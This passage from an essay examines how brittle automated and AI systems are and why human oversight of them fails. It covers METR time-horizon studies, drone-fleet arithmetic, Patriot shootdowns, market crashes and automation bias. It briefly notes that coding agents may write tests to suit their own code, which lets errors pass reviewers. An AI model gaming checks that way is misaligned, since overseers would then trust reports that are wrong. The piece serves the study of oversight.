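Cummings (2021), in *Rethinking the Maturity of Artificial Intelligence in Safety-Critical Settings*, explains the brittleness of learned systems using cognitive science's distinction between bottom-up reasoning, which builds a picture of the world from sensory information, and top-down reasoning, which fills gaps in that picture from experience and expectation. A driver on a snowy road sees bits of the lane marking and infers the rest. A computer vision system has learned to associate certain patterns of edges with a lane, so if snow covers those edges, it may be unable to identify the lane.

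She arranges driving on a ladder of four rungs, with more uncertainty on each:

1. Skill: keeping the car between two clear lines.
2. Rules: seeing a stop sign and going through the procedure for stopping.
3. Knowledge: recognising a stop sign that is half hidden by leaves.
4. Expertise: deciding what to do when several signs contradict each other.

Machine learning does well at the lowest level, where most driving takes place, if the sensors work. Problems arise when a situation requires a higher level than the machine can handle. In one of Cummings's cases, a lorry driver slowly reversed towards a driverless shuttle to get more room, expecting the shuttle to back up too, as any driver would. The shuttle had no rule for this and couldn't reverse anyway, so the two vehicles collided.

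Engineers usually respond to such cases by collecting more examples. Cummings doubts they can ever collect enough, because every new sensor and every new set of conditions needs its own data. The data can also have gaps where no person would think to look. Researchers put four small black and white stickers on a stop sign, and a vision system read it as a 45-mile-an-hour speed limit. Others made a system mislabel an image by changing a single pixel. Scharre describes image classifiers that identified patterns resembling television static as animals, with over 99.6% confidence. A dispatcher would naturally use confidence scores to decide which flights to check, but she would then miss errors made with high confidence.

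Cummings wrote that machine learning "fundamentally lacks the ability to leverage top-down reasoning", and she had in mind the vision systems of cars and radiology departments. The word "fundamentally" now looks too strong. By late 2026, OpenAI's agents were completing nearly half of its two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided, according to the company, and it is hard to see how they could do so without inferring a good deal from context.

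Cummings's other argument is stronger. Companies like to show a system working in sunshine on well-marked roads, but such demonstrations give little evidence of how it would perform in snow. NASA grades the maturity of technology on a nine-level scale, from a basic idea to something proven in operation. Boeing's 737 was at level nine after fifty years of flying, and people assumed the 737 MAX was too, although Cummings puts its new control software at five or six. By the same reasoning, a delivery drone that has flown safely for years is untested again after a major software update.

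### Why reliability falls with length

Suppose a job has 100 steps, each step goes right 99% of the time, and any mistake ruins the job. The chance of finishing is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. At 99.9% a step it is about 90%. To finish 99 jobs out of 100, the machine can afford a mistake in only about one step in 10,000. (Real agents catch some of their own mistakes, which helps.)

The same arithmetic works with time in place of steps. If an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of a task, its chance of success falls exponentially with the task's length. Its chance of completing a task of length *t* is 2^(−*t*/*h*), where *h* is its 50% time horizon. Setting this to 0.8 gives *t* = *h* × log₂1.25, so the 80% horizon should be about 0.32 times the 50% horizon.

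METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has measured the task lengths at which Claude Opus 4.5 succeeds 50% and 80% of the time. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives the 50% horizon, on METR's original set of tasks, as 4 hours and 49 minutes. If the failure rate were constant throughout a task, the 80% horizon would be 93 minutes, but METR measured 27 minutes.

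Earlier models had a smaller gap. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced METR's method, found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than the 50% ones. A constant failure rate would make them about three times shorter. For Opus 4.5, the 80% horizon is nearly eleven times shorter. Some of that difference is probably noise, since METR's margin of error for the model's 50% horizon extended beyond 20 hours.

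The philosopher Toby Ord, who had proposed the constant rate in 2025, gave it up the following February. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, was persuaded by an analysis in which Gus Hamilton fitted a more flexible formula, the Weibull curve, to METR's data. Under this curve the chance of success is exp(−(*t*/*s*)^*k*), where *s* stretches the curve and *k* sets its shape. If *k* is 1, the failure rate is constant. Below 1 it falls as the task goes on, and above 1 it rises. Hamilton got a *k* below 1 for every model, mostly around 0.6. The ratio of the two horizons then becomes 0.32^(1/*k*), which allows some predictions for Opus 4.5:

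| Assumption | 80% horizon | 99% horizon |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Constant failure rate (*k* = 1) | 93 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Falling failure rate (*k* = 0.6) | 44 minutes | 15 seconds |
| METR's measurement | 27 minutes | None |

A falling failure rate closes most of the gap. A *k* of about 0.48 would fit the 27 minutes, but Hamilton's estimate for Opus 4.5 was similar to those for other models, which puzzled Ord. Ord also warns that METR's own formula fits slightly better than the Weibull curve and gives a 99% horizon 20 times as long. Much useful work needs 99% reliability, and nobody really knows how long a task today's agents can do at that level.

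The rate may also fall only because the riskiest flights tend to fail first, leaving the safer ones. Suppose the software has a 1% chance of failing in each minute on 100 flights over familiar streets, and a 20% chance on 100 flights in a gale. About 10.5% of all the flights fail in the first minute. After ten minutes, about 90 of the flights over familiar streets are still going, but only 11 of those in the gale. The failure rate for the whole group has therefore dropped to about 3% a minute, although the risk to each remaining flight hasn't changed.

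Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that any METR-style curve that seems to show a falling failure rate could equally come from tasks that each have a constant or even rising rate, as long as the tasks differ enough in difficulty. More data of the same kind wouldn't resolve the ambiguity.

Running each task twice might help show whether an agent's failure rate stays constant as it works. If the rate is constant, two runs of a one-hour task should both succeed about as often as one run of a two-hour task, since the agent works for two hours either way. If the agent gets worse as it goes, it is more likely to fail in the second hour of a long run than in the first hour of a fresh one, so the two short runs both succeed more often than the long run does.

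When Zhao applied this test to METR's data, no model showed clear signs of a falling rate. On the original tasks, the five strongest models all showed signs of a rising rate. On METR's revised tasks, only three of the five models that Zhao could test in the same way showed these signs, and none of the ten strongest did when he used only tasks that people had been timed on. The method assumes that repeated runs are independent and that a long task is like a short one with more of the same work at the end. METR's data can't confirm either assumption.

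The preprint *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) also concludes that the failure rate rises, and reports a collapse within as few as 16 steps when agents direct themselves. This is evidence against Ord's reading, though the experiment measured steps rather than the human hours METR uses.

Zhao cites a result by Nguyen and Fithian on repeated runs. When METR ran the same task several times with the same model, the runs either all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases. If the runs had been independent, that figure would have been about 60%. So an agent seems either able or unable to do a given task, and chance matters less than its overall success rate suggests.

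If the failure rate climbs during a flight, the dispatcher should keep flights short or check on each drone halfway. If some kinds of flight nearly always fail and others almost never do, she would do better to find out which kinds fail and refuse them.

### Whether brittleness is fading

The newest measurements look much better than those for Opus 4.5. Marcus's *Misplaced panic over AI progress* puts the 50% horizon of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from early 2026, at about sixteen hours, based on METR's chart. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives its 80% horizon as four hours, close to the roughly five hours that a constant failure rate would predict. However, sixteen hours is near the limit of what METR's tasks can measure. If the true 50% horizon is longer, the gap between the predicted and measured 80% horizons is wider.

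Marcus objects that a 50% success rate is a low bar and shows nothing about reliability. He has a point about the published headlines, but reliability is improving as well, at least at the 80% level. The 80% horizon rose about ninefold between the two models. METR changed its tasks in between, but that probably explains little of the rise, because METR (2026) reports that the change raised the 50% estimate for Opus 4.5 by only 11%. In its original paper, METR said its data were too limited to measure horizons confidently at 95%.

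The gains may be speeding up. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and concluded in November that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks. METR thinks the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace. It cautions that the index behind the estimate is made up of tasks that are easy to check and may overstate the improvement. Before publication, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful.

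A model's measured ability also depends on the test. When METR revised its tasks, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, and its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, although the models hadn't changed. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) notes that METR's estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 had a range of 5 to 66 hours. The range was wide because the model had solved some of the hardest tasks, leaving few that could show where it would fail. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) calls even the expanded set of tasks nearly saturated.

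In assessing brittleness, the choice of benchmark tasks matters more than their number. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes its tasks as self-contained and well specified, so that they are fair to both people and machines. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, lists other ways they are tidier than real work: a computer scores every task, no other agents are involved, resources are seldom scarce, and mistakes are penalized in very few tasks. Witkin concludes that we can learn almost nothing from the benchmark. That is too harsh, because models do get much better at the same tasks. But they do these tasks in nearly ideal conditions, and brittleness concerns how they perform when conditions are poor.

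Naam tried to measure the difference using figures the companies published about their own work. He estimates that the 80% horizon on real internal tasks is about 16 minutes for OpenAI, after an upward correction for vague or impossible assignments, and 9 minutes for Google. His extrapolation of METR's trend to the same models overstates these horizons by a factor of 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google.

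Part of that gap arises because METR times people who are new to a project, and an expert who knows it may be up to ten times as fast. Adjusting for the full factor of ten still leaves a gap of three or four times, probably because real work is messier.

The range of situations in which machines can be relied on has grown very fast, but it still has limits. Scharre points out that a more sophisticated system copes with more situations, but its operators find it harder to predict which ones it won't cope with. The dispatcher could probably list what a simple drone can't do, but she might not learn what a very capable one can't do until it fails.

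### From one failure to many

Drones running the same software will make the same mistake, possibly all at once, while human dispatchers having a bad day will make different ones. Scharre regards this as a major difference between autonomous weapons and soldiers, since thousands of people are extremely unlikely to go wrong in precisely the same way.

Independent and shared faults can produce the same average number of failures but leave different numbers uncorrected. If each of 200 daily flights has a 1 in 100 chance of going wrong independently of the rest, the dispatcher gets about two failures a day. If a shared fault instead makes all 200 go wrong on one day in 100, the average is still two a day. But she can correct only six an hour, or 48 in a shift, so on the bad day 152 go uncorrected.

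Scharre defines a machine's damage potential as the damage it can do before a person stops it. He compares three weapons that could all use the same sensor and software to find enemy radars. A HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes towards a radar that someone has picked. A Harpy circles for over two and a half hours and dives into whichever radar it finds. A hypothetical drone could stay up for 8 to 24 hours and fire without approval until it ran out of missiles. If the software mistook friendly radars for hostile ones, the same error would probably do little damage in the missile but could do a great deal in the drone.

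For a fleet, a rough version is

harm before a stop = copies × actions per minute × minutes to stop × harm per action.

Suppose a bad update makes each of a company's drones cross a road at windscreen height every two minutes. Most drivers brake in time, so the average damage per crossing is only $50. The dispatcher needs six minutes to understand the problem. She can then ground all the drones with one command if the company has given her one. Otherwise, she has to ground them one at a time, which takes five seconds per drone.

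| Fleet | How she stops it | Average minutes to stop a drone | Dangerous crossings | Harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 drones | One command | 6 | 60 | $3,000 |
| 20 drones | One at a time | 6.8 | 68 | $3,400 |
| 2,000 drones | One command | 6 | 6,000 | $300,000 |
| 2,000 drones | One at a time | 89 | About 89,000 | About $4.5 million |

A single command that grounds every drone makes little difference in a fleet of 20, but it saves over $4 million in a fleet of 2,000, because grounding that many individually takes nearly three hours. A company that grows from 20 drones to 2,000 without changing the controls multiplies its potential damage by 1,300, even if its software is as reliable as before. The company also needs to be sure the command will work when the software fails. Scharre warns that people who supervise weapons from a distance can stop them only through software, which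 the fault or the hacker may also have disabled.

A single automated system can do as much damage as many if it acts fast enough. In late July 2012 the American trading firm Knight Capital installed new code, in stages over several days, on seven of its eight order-routing servers and missed the eighth. The new code reused an old switch. When the code went live on 1 August, the switch on the eighth server still activated a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The function worked more or less as its programmers had intended, but a later change to the system had disconnected it from the counter that showed when an order was complete, so it kept sending orders.

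The Securities and Exchange Commission later found that Knight made over four million trades in 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 customer orders, and lost more than $460 million. It made about 89,000 trades a minute, at an average loss of about $115 each. Staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, but those servers then began to malfunction in the same way. At the average rate of loss, the six minutes allowed for the dispatcher to understand what is happening would have cost Knight around $60 million.

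Failures also spread between systems that share no software, if one depends on another. On 20 October 2025 Amazon Web Services, which rents computing to a large part of the internet, had an outage that began in the program maintaining the address of one database service. Amazon later explained that one copy of this program was running unusually slowly. It had checked that its list of addresses was the latest, but by the time it applied the list, a newer one was in place, and it overwrote that one. Another copy of the program then deleted the old list in a routine clean-up, which left the service with no address, and the automation couldn't repair it. The failure spread to other Amazon services that relied on the database, and to companies that relied on those services.

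Microsoft's Azure had a large outage later that month after a faulty configuration change, and Cloudflare had one in November. At Cloudflare, a file regularly sent to its whole network doubled in size and exceeded a limit in the software that read it, crashing that software on machines around the world. Woods regards these outages as the benchmark for a new kind of risk, in which a breakdown in one unit cuts off critical services to many organisations that seem unrelated to it. He also cites a study of eighteen aviation incidents that found isolated faults spreading through the links between automated systems on a single aircraft.

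Chains of AI agents have such links by design, since one agent's output is often the next one's input. *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (Ahmed, Anni and Rony, 2026) argues that errors can grow as they pass along the chain and become hard to trace. The paper offers no measurements, so how often this happens is unknown, but the calculation for 100 steps at 99% also applies to 100 agents that each rely on the previous one's output.

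Competing machines can make failures worse, because their owners don't tell each other how they work. On 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones share index lost nearly 10% of its value within minutes. The official report traced the crash to a program that sold in 20 minutes what would normally have taken hours to sell, and to its interaction with high-frequency trading programs. The cause is still disputed, and prosecutors later charged a London trader with market manipulation. Regulators responded with circuit breakers that halt trading after a sharp fall, and over 1,000 of them tripped on one day in August 2015. Scharre worries that armies have nobody who could call a halt for both sides.

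### Normal accidents and the submarine reply

Scharre builds his case on the work of the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that some systems are bound to have accidents, however careful people are. These systems are complex, so their parts interact in ways nobody foresaw, and tightly coupled, so one failure leads to the next before anyone can step in. Perrow called the results "normal accidents" because they are inevitable, though they may be rare.

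His main example is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Moisture from a leaky seal got into an unrelated system, which shut off two cooling pumps. Emergency pumps started, but somebody had left their valve closed, and a repair tag on the control panel hid the light that would have shown it. The reactor overheated and shut itself down. A relief valve then opened to release pressure and stuck open, and its indicator light failed too. All this took 13 seconds. The operators, who had about 2,000 alarms in the control room, found the closed valve after eight minutes and the stuck one after two hours and twenty minutes. They had plenty of controls, but how long they took to stop the accident depended on working out what was wrong.

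Scharre finds the same pattern in the American Patriot air defence system, which shot down two friendly aircraft in Iraq in 2003. In the first case, the software misidentified a British Tornado as a missile, the electronic identification of friendly aircraft didn't work, and the operator accepted the classification. The crew could have survived if any one of these failures hadn't happened. In the second case, interference made a nonexistent missile appear on the radar. The operators switched the battery to "ready", apparently without realising that it was set to fire automatically, and its missile hit a US Navy jet.

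Those were 2 of the Patriot's 11 engagements in the war. Coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties past 60 batteries, which gave millions of encounters, so the system was very reliable per encounter. Scharre points out that a fault rate of 1 in 10,000 would sound safe to most officials but could still mean hundreds of friendly aircraft lost in a major campaign.

He concludes that testing and training reduce such accidents without eliminating them, so designers should limit the damage that follows. This is his main reason for keeping a person in the loop. The Patriot's operators failed to prevent either shooting, but people stopped the batteries afterwards. Requiring approval for each shot gives people a chance to stop after a mistake, much as a circuit breaker halts trading in a market. A machine that fires on its own might have repeated the first mistake until it ran out of missiles.

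Other researchers reply that some organisations, which they call high-reliability organisations, run dangerous, complex systems for decades with hardly any accidents. They credit this record to highly trained people, a constant expectation that something will go wrong, and the habit of learning from near misses. The US Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat between 1915 and 1963. After USS Thresher sank in 1963, the Navy introduced SUBSAFE, a programme of strict checks on design, materials, construction and testing. By 2003 the Navy had lost one more submarine, which SUBSAFE had not certified.

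Scharre accepts the submarine service's safety record but doubts that others could match it. The service is a small and unusual community, Russian submarines have had far more accidents, and he thinks it would be effectively impossible to hold every autonomous weapon in every army to the same standard. The work required is also daunting. NASA used teams of engineers to eliminate the known errors in the space shuttle's software, which had about 500,000 lines of code, while the F-35 fighter has over 20 million.

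Perrow's claim is almost impossible to refute, because anything with a chance above zero will happen eventually. It is more useful to debate how long that takes, and SUBSAFE is strong evidence that organisation makes a great deal of difference. SUBSAFE is weaker evidence about AI agents. The Navy could learn from near misses because its submarines stayed much the same for years, whereas a company that replaces its model every few months has to find out each time which old lessons still apply.

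Woods argues that systems need graceful extensibility, the ability to stretch when events push them to the edge of what they can handle. It is the opposite of brittleness. Every person and machine has a limited capacity to respond to the next problem. Once that capacity is gone, help comes too late, so the system has to start adapting while some capacity remains.

The dispatcher can correct six flights an hour. In a storm, problems reach four an hour, and the rate is rising by one every half hour. The office staff need an hour to get to their screens, so if she calls them when the rate is four, they will be ready as it reaches six. If she waits until it reaches six, it will be eight before they can help. The drones could similarly turn back as the wind approaches the strongest the company has tested them in. Such rules work for limits that somebody measures, but the drone with the March map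 gets no such warning unless its software also compares the map with the camera's images.

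## How people and organisations come to overrate machines

A dispatcher can turn her drones back before a storm only if she has a fair idea of what they can't handle, and she forms that idea mostly by watching them succeed. Some prices make it easier to say whether she relies on them too much. Suppose a check takes her a minute and costs the company 50 cents, and a mishandled flight that nobody catches costs $100 on average. If a check always finds the problem, it is worth making whenever

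error rate × $100 > $0.50,

which means whenever the software mishandles more than 1 flight in 200. At the actual rate of 1 in 100 she should check every flight. If the engineers got the rate down to 1 in 1,000, a check would save 10 cents on average and she should let the drones get on with it.

Calibrated trust depends on the error rate in this way, so a dispatcher who checks less isn't necessarily careless. She overtrusts the software if she thinks the rate is below 1 in 200 when it is above that, and undertrusts it in the opposite case. Human factors researchers call the resulting behaviour misuse and disuse. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) also distinguishes two kinds of mistake caused by automation bias. An error of commission is following bad advice, and an error of omission is missing a problem that the machine didn't flag.

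Sometimes a person has to choose between the machine's judgement and her own. Abbass, Petraki and colleagues (2015), in *Trusted Autonomy and Cognitive Cyber Symbiosis*, set out the four possibilities:

| | She trusts the machine | She distrusts it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **It is better than she is** | Sound reliance | Disuse |
| **It is worse than she is** | Misuse | Sound self-reliance |

A person can reasonably rely on a machine that isn't good at a task, as long as it is better at it than she is. A new dispatcher, for example, might be right to follow software that a veteran should overrule.

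### How trust gets ahead of the evidence

If the dispatcher has time to check only half of the 200 daily flights, she finds one of the two mishandled ones. Dividing by the 100 flights she checked would give her the right rate, 1 in 100. But if she thinks back over the whole day and divides by 200, she gets 1 in 200, and checking no longer seems worth the trouble. So she checks only a quarter of the flights and finds one problem every other day. The software now seems to have improved to 1 in 400, although only her checking has changed. Some of the errors she misses will surface when customers complain, but a drone that flies too close to a window and hits nothing leaves no trace.

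People also tend to start with a favourable guess about how well a machine performs. *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001) describes experiments in which students looked at about 200 photographs of terrain, each for three quarters of a second, and said whether a camouflaged soldier was present. About half the photographs contained one. A program called the contrast detector also gave a verdict, which was right 60%, 75% or 90% of the time, depending on the group.

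When students saw the detector's verdict before answering, their error score was 0.27 if the detector was wrong and 0.13 if it was right. Dzindolet and her colleagues took this as a sign of misuse, but that is less clear in absolute numbers. If the scores are treated as plain error rates, which is only roughly correct, students using the detector that was right 90% of the time would make about 5 errors on the 20 photographs out of 200 that it got wrong, and 23 on the 180 it got right. Someone who always copied the detector would make 20 errors instead of 28. So with a good detector, most of the students' mistakes would have come from not following it.

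In other experiments the students answered before seeing the detector's verdict. At the end they could earn 50 cents in cafeteria coupons for each correct answer in ten randomly chosen trials, and they chose whether to be paid for their own answers or the detector's. Even among students who had just learned that the detector did far better than they did, 81% chose their own.

A later paper, *The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003), suggests how people get from one error to the other. It found that students considered the aid trustworthy at first, but after seeing it make mistakes they distrusted even reliable aids. Telling them why it might err restored their trust, whether or not the aid was reliable. According to Abbass and colleagues, disuse disappeared when students received continuous feedback comparing the aid's performance with their own;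 a total at the end hadn't been enough. The delivery company could copy this by showing running scores for the software and the dispatcher side by side.

### Automation bias with AI assistants

The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues deliberately gave radiologists a good first impression of an AI system. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%.

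The correct suggestions presumably helped, so this drop overstates the harm of wrong advice compared with no advice. But *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which wrong AI advice lowered accuracy below the unaided level.

Other recent experiments found people much harder to sway. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples, with AI support in 560 assessments. They switched to the AI's side of a 25% threshold only 67 times, and 38 of those switches were from a right answer to a wrong one. The paper reports those 38 as an automation bias rate of about 7% of all 560 assessments. That probably understates how easily the experts were misled, because the AI was right in some of the 560. Time pressure didn't make switches from right to wrong more common, though the resulting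 estimates seemed to be further off.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with the general public. Both groups rejected correct AI advice more often than they accepted wrong advice. The cadets accepted wrong advice less often than the public did, but were no more likely to accept correct advice. In *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models* (2026), participants' accuracy rose from 45.7% to 57.5% after they read an AI's analysis, although all but one of the models also did some harm. Participants' beliefs didn't change in 59% of cases.

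In these last three studies, people committed to an answer before they saw the AI's, as did the students who bet their coupons on themselves. I suspect this order matters a good deal, though the tasks and the people also differed.

 *Trusting the Tool* notes that asking people to decide first reduces over-reliance. It may also make them slower to accept good advice.

Language models might make matters worse because they write fluently. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) says their explanations make advice seem more credible. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls an added effect on automation bias plausible but found no direct test of it. In a trial in real clinics, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* found that the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help were practically indistinguishable from those of doctors who didn't. This is good evidence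 against wholesale copying, but it doesn't show that the doctors would have caught a serious mistake.

### What developers check

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers in the summer of 2025 about how they supervise coding agents. Twelve of them worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. Nearly all the supervision took place before the agent started or after it finished. The developers wrote standing instructions and lists of forbidden actions, agreed a plan with the agent, and later reviewed its code. They rarely watched an agent at work, probably because they had split the job into pieces small enough for it to finish quickly.

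Reviewing was the hard part. There was a great deal of code, the developers hadn't written it, and after each correction they felt they had to read it all again in case the agent had changed something else. They got by with four shortcuts:

- They judged the work by the agent's plan and assumed that it had followed the plan.
- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed the code and the agent's summaries for anything odd.
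- They trusted the agent on subjects they didn't know.

Tests are a reasonable shortcut for checking an agent's code if a person has reviewed them, but a poor one if the agent wrote them to suit that code. Trusting the agent on unfamiliar subjects is more worrying, because developers rely on it most where they are least able to notice a mistake. One developer shipped a feature in a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier. Another gave two agents the same prompt and felt safer when they agreed, but agreement is weak evidence if both tend to make the same mistakes.

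Some of the developers did adjust their checking to the stakes. One read every line of serious code because colleagues would ask how it worked, and another let agents "run wild" on prototypes. Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations rather than laziness. That seems fair, but the shortcuts can still let errors through.

The interviews didn't measure approval fatigue, the loss of attention in people who must approve a long series of mostly harmless requests, but it is easy to see how it could arise. A dispatcher who approves 200 flights a day without looking is right 99% of the time. If the software improves to 1 error in 1,000, she will go five days on average between requests she should refuse.

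The closest experimental evidence comes from a randomised experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), in which 2,784 people checked an AI's suggested annotations. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if correcting it took extra work, or if they had a favourable view of AI. A company that lets people approve with one click but makes them fill in a form to refuse is therefore likely to get more approvals than it should. Experienced users of Claude Code, who stop approving each step individually and interrupt more often instead, may have found a sensible way to avoid this problem.

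### The Patriot shootings of 2003

The American crews who shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18 over Iraq had learned to trust the Patriot system without question. Hawley (2017) explains how they came to trust it in *Patriot Wars*. He is an engineering psychologist who began working on Patriot in the late 1970s and later led the Army's study of the crews' actions.

Patriot has a semi-automatic mode, in which an operator must authorise each shot, and an automatic mode, in which it fires unless an operator stops it. Engineers adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a system from the early 1970s for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at much lower altitudes, where the sky is more crowded and objects are easier to confuse. Early studies that Hawley worked on suggested that the software was too brittle for these conditions, and when the Army introduced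 Patriot in 1984, it advised against using automatic mode.

In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraqi Scud missiles arrived too fast for operators to manage each step, so crews switched Patriot to automatic. Anecdotal reports described near misses with friendly aircraft, but there was no disaster, and the Army was very pleased with the system afterwards. Even its success against the Scuds was disputed, though. Theodore Postol, a critic of Patriot, told Congress in April 1992 that optical evidence indicated high miss rates.

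Hawley wrote a paper that year warning of the dangers of supervising automatic air defences, but it had no effect. The Army then reduced its crews' training and experience.

In 2003 the software took the Tornado for the kind of missile that homes in on radars, so the rules allowed the crew to fire in self-defence. Afterwards, commanders wanted a second look before any shot. They left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby so that nothing could fire. When the nonexistent missile appeared on the radar, the tactical director at battalion level ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He only wanted them to prepare, but with the batteries still in automatic mode, taking the launchers off standby allowed them to fire, and the first available one did. The missile's own seeker found no ballistic missile and locked on to the F-18.

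An Army board of inquiry recommended a reprimand for the tactical director for not aborting the missile in flight. Hawley thinks this was hindsight, since the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. The board also criticised that training for emphasising "rote drills" over critical thinking. Major General Michael Vane, the commander at the Army's air defence school, asked how crews could be alert at the right moment after "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom", and commissioned the study that Hawley led.

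Hawley concluded that the Army had trusted the system naively, had not prepared crews to oversee it, and had not accepted that supervising an automatic system is a different job from operating a manual one. Policy required "positive human control", but nobody had clearly defined the term, and in practice having someone at the console was enough. In his view, an automated system with a badly trained crew is in effect fully automated.

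Hawley has some stake in this account because the Army ignored his warning. He says a senior member of the investigating team told him that the 1992 paper had predicted everything that happened. He also admits that researchers like him can predict what kinds of error people will make, but not when or how many. Even that limited foresight would have justified longer training. The Army has since taught crews to question the system's classifications. As of 2017, however, it had not lengthened their training much, and crews still made similar mistakes in tests when events departed from the script.

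### Designers, buyers and Doyle's Catch

The Army was hardly unusual in what it believed. Bradshaw and colleagues list seven myths that they think mislead the people who design and pay for autonomous systems:

1. Autonomy is a single property.
2. Levels of autonomy are a sound basis for planning development.
3. Autonomy is a component that engineers can add to a machine.
4. "Autonomous systems" really are autonomous.
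5. Full autonomy removes the need for people and machines to collaborate.
6. A more autonomous machine simply replaces a person or multiplies what she can do.
7. Full autonomy is possible and always desirable.

The fifth and sixth are especially tempting to buyers because they imply savings on wages. A US Navy programme began with the belief that more autonomous machines would allow large ships to sail with smaller crews. Bradshaw and colleagues reply that when a machine takes over a task, people have new work to do, such as setting its goals and monitoring it. This work requires different expertise and does not always take fewer people.

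They also cite the "law of stretched systems", which Woods formulated with Erik Hollnagel: organisations use any improvement to demand more work at a faster pace. If the delivery company buys better software, it will probably give the dispatcher more drones rather than a shorter day. The essay's expectation that machines would remain narrow for the foreseeable future now looks less accurate, but the law seems to apply to OpenAI's researchers, who work with several agents.

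Woods's slides *Releasing the Adaptive Power of Human Systems* (2015) contrast what operators and developers say about the same machines. Operators ask what the machine is doing and how to stop it. Developers reply that the system performed as designed, that people behaved erratically, and that the next version will be better. Woods sums up the developers' attitude in a phrase he dates to 1984: "A little more technology will be enough, this time".

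Demonstrations encourage this optimism. Modern simulation and prototyping tools let engineers demonstrate almost anything if conditions are ideal enough, but a system must be far more robust to work in ordinary ones. Woods calls this gap Doyle's Catch, after the control engineer John Doyle, who described it with David Alderson in 2010.

Even under realistic conditions, a short demonstration is weak evidence of reliability. Software that mishandles 1 flight in 100 has a 60% chance of completing 50 flights without a fault. To be 95% confident that the fault rate is below 1 in 1,000, a buyer would need to see about 3,000 flawless flights in a row.

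Military buyers often discover a system's shortcomings too late. Hawley describes how the Pentagon commits to detailed requirements at the outset and leaves most of the serious testing until a system is nearly complete, when there is rarely time or money to redesign it.

### When better software lets more errors through

Sometimes the next version really is better. In the table below, the delivery company improves its software tenfold, expands, and checks less.

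| | Old software | New software |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flights a day | 200 | 20,000 |
| Error rate | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Mishandled flights a day | 2 | 20 |
| Share caught | Half | A tenth |
| Errors that slip through each day | 1 | 18 |
| Risk of an uncaught error per flight | 1 in 200 | About 1 in 1,100 |

Each flight is more than five times as safe, but 18 times as many errors get through in total. Overtrust explains rather little of this. If dispatchers still caught half the errors, 10 a day would get through, so the decline in checking adds 8 and the rest of the increase comes from flying more. Even that decline may not be a mistake, since at 50 cents a check and $100 an error, checking software this good costs more than it saves. This counts against the claim that overrated machines cause the worst outcomes, because the company may have judged its software correctly.

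The company may still have misjudged the cost of an error. With 20,000 flights a day, the sky is more crowded, so a drone that goes off course is more likely to hit others. Once an uncaught error costs more than $500 on average, checking is worth the money again, even at an error rate of 1 in 1,000. A company that watches only its error rate could easily miss this.

Whether 18 errors are worse than 1 also depends on what the extra flights replace. If they replace vans that did more harm, the town is safer. If they carry parcels that nobody would otherwise have ordered, the town has 17 more uncaught errors a day.

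### What undertrust costs

Suppose the company expanded anyway but kept the old software because it distrusted the new. An error in 1 of every 100 flights would mean 200 errors a day across 20,000 flights. If half were caught, 100 a day would go uncaught instead of 18.

Doctors may be giving up gains that language models could bring them. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial that gave half of 50 physicians access to a language model while they all worked through written cases. Those with the model scored 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that could easily be chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it, so most of its advantage on these cases was lost when a doctor used it. However, written cases leave out much of a doctor's work, and some of the physicians may not have known how to use the model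 well.

After the F-18 was lost in Iraq, the Air Force overcorrected for overtrust by barring Patriot crews from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for crews to ask, so Patriot was effectively out of the war. Luckily, no more missiles came. Hawley still thinks automatic mode is right for a saturation attack, in which many missiles arrive at once. Operators who insisted on controlling each engagement could be overwhelmed.

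## Why supervisors lose the attention, skill and time to intervene

Even a dispatcher who trusts her software exactly as much as it deserves can fail to rescue a drone. She may be looking at another screen, she may have forgotten how to fly, or the drone may hit a wall before she has worked out what is wrong. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in a short paper, *Ironies of Automation*, that automation itself produces these failures. Her argument runs roughly like this:

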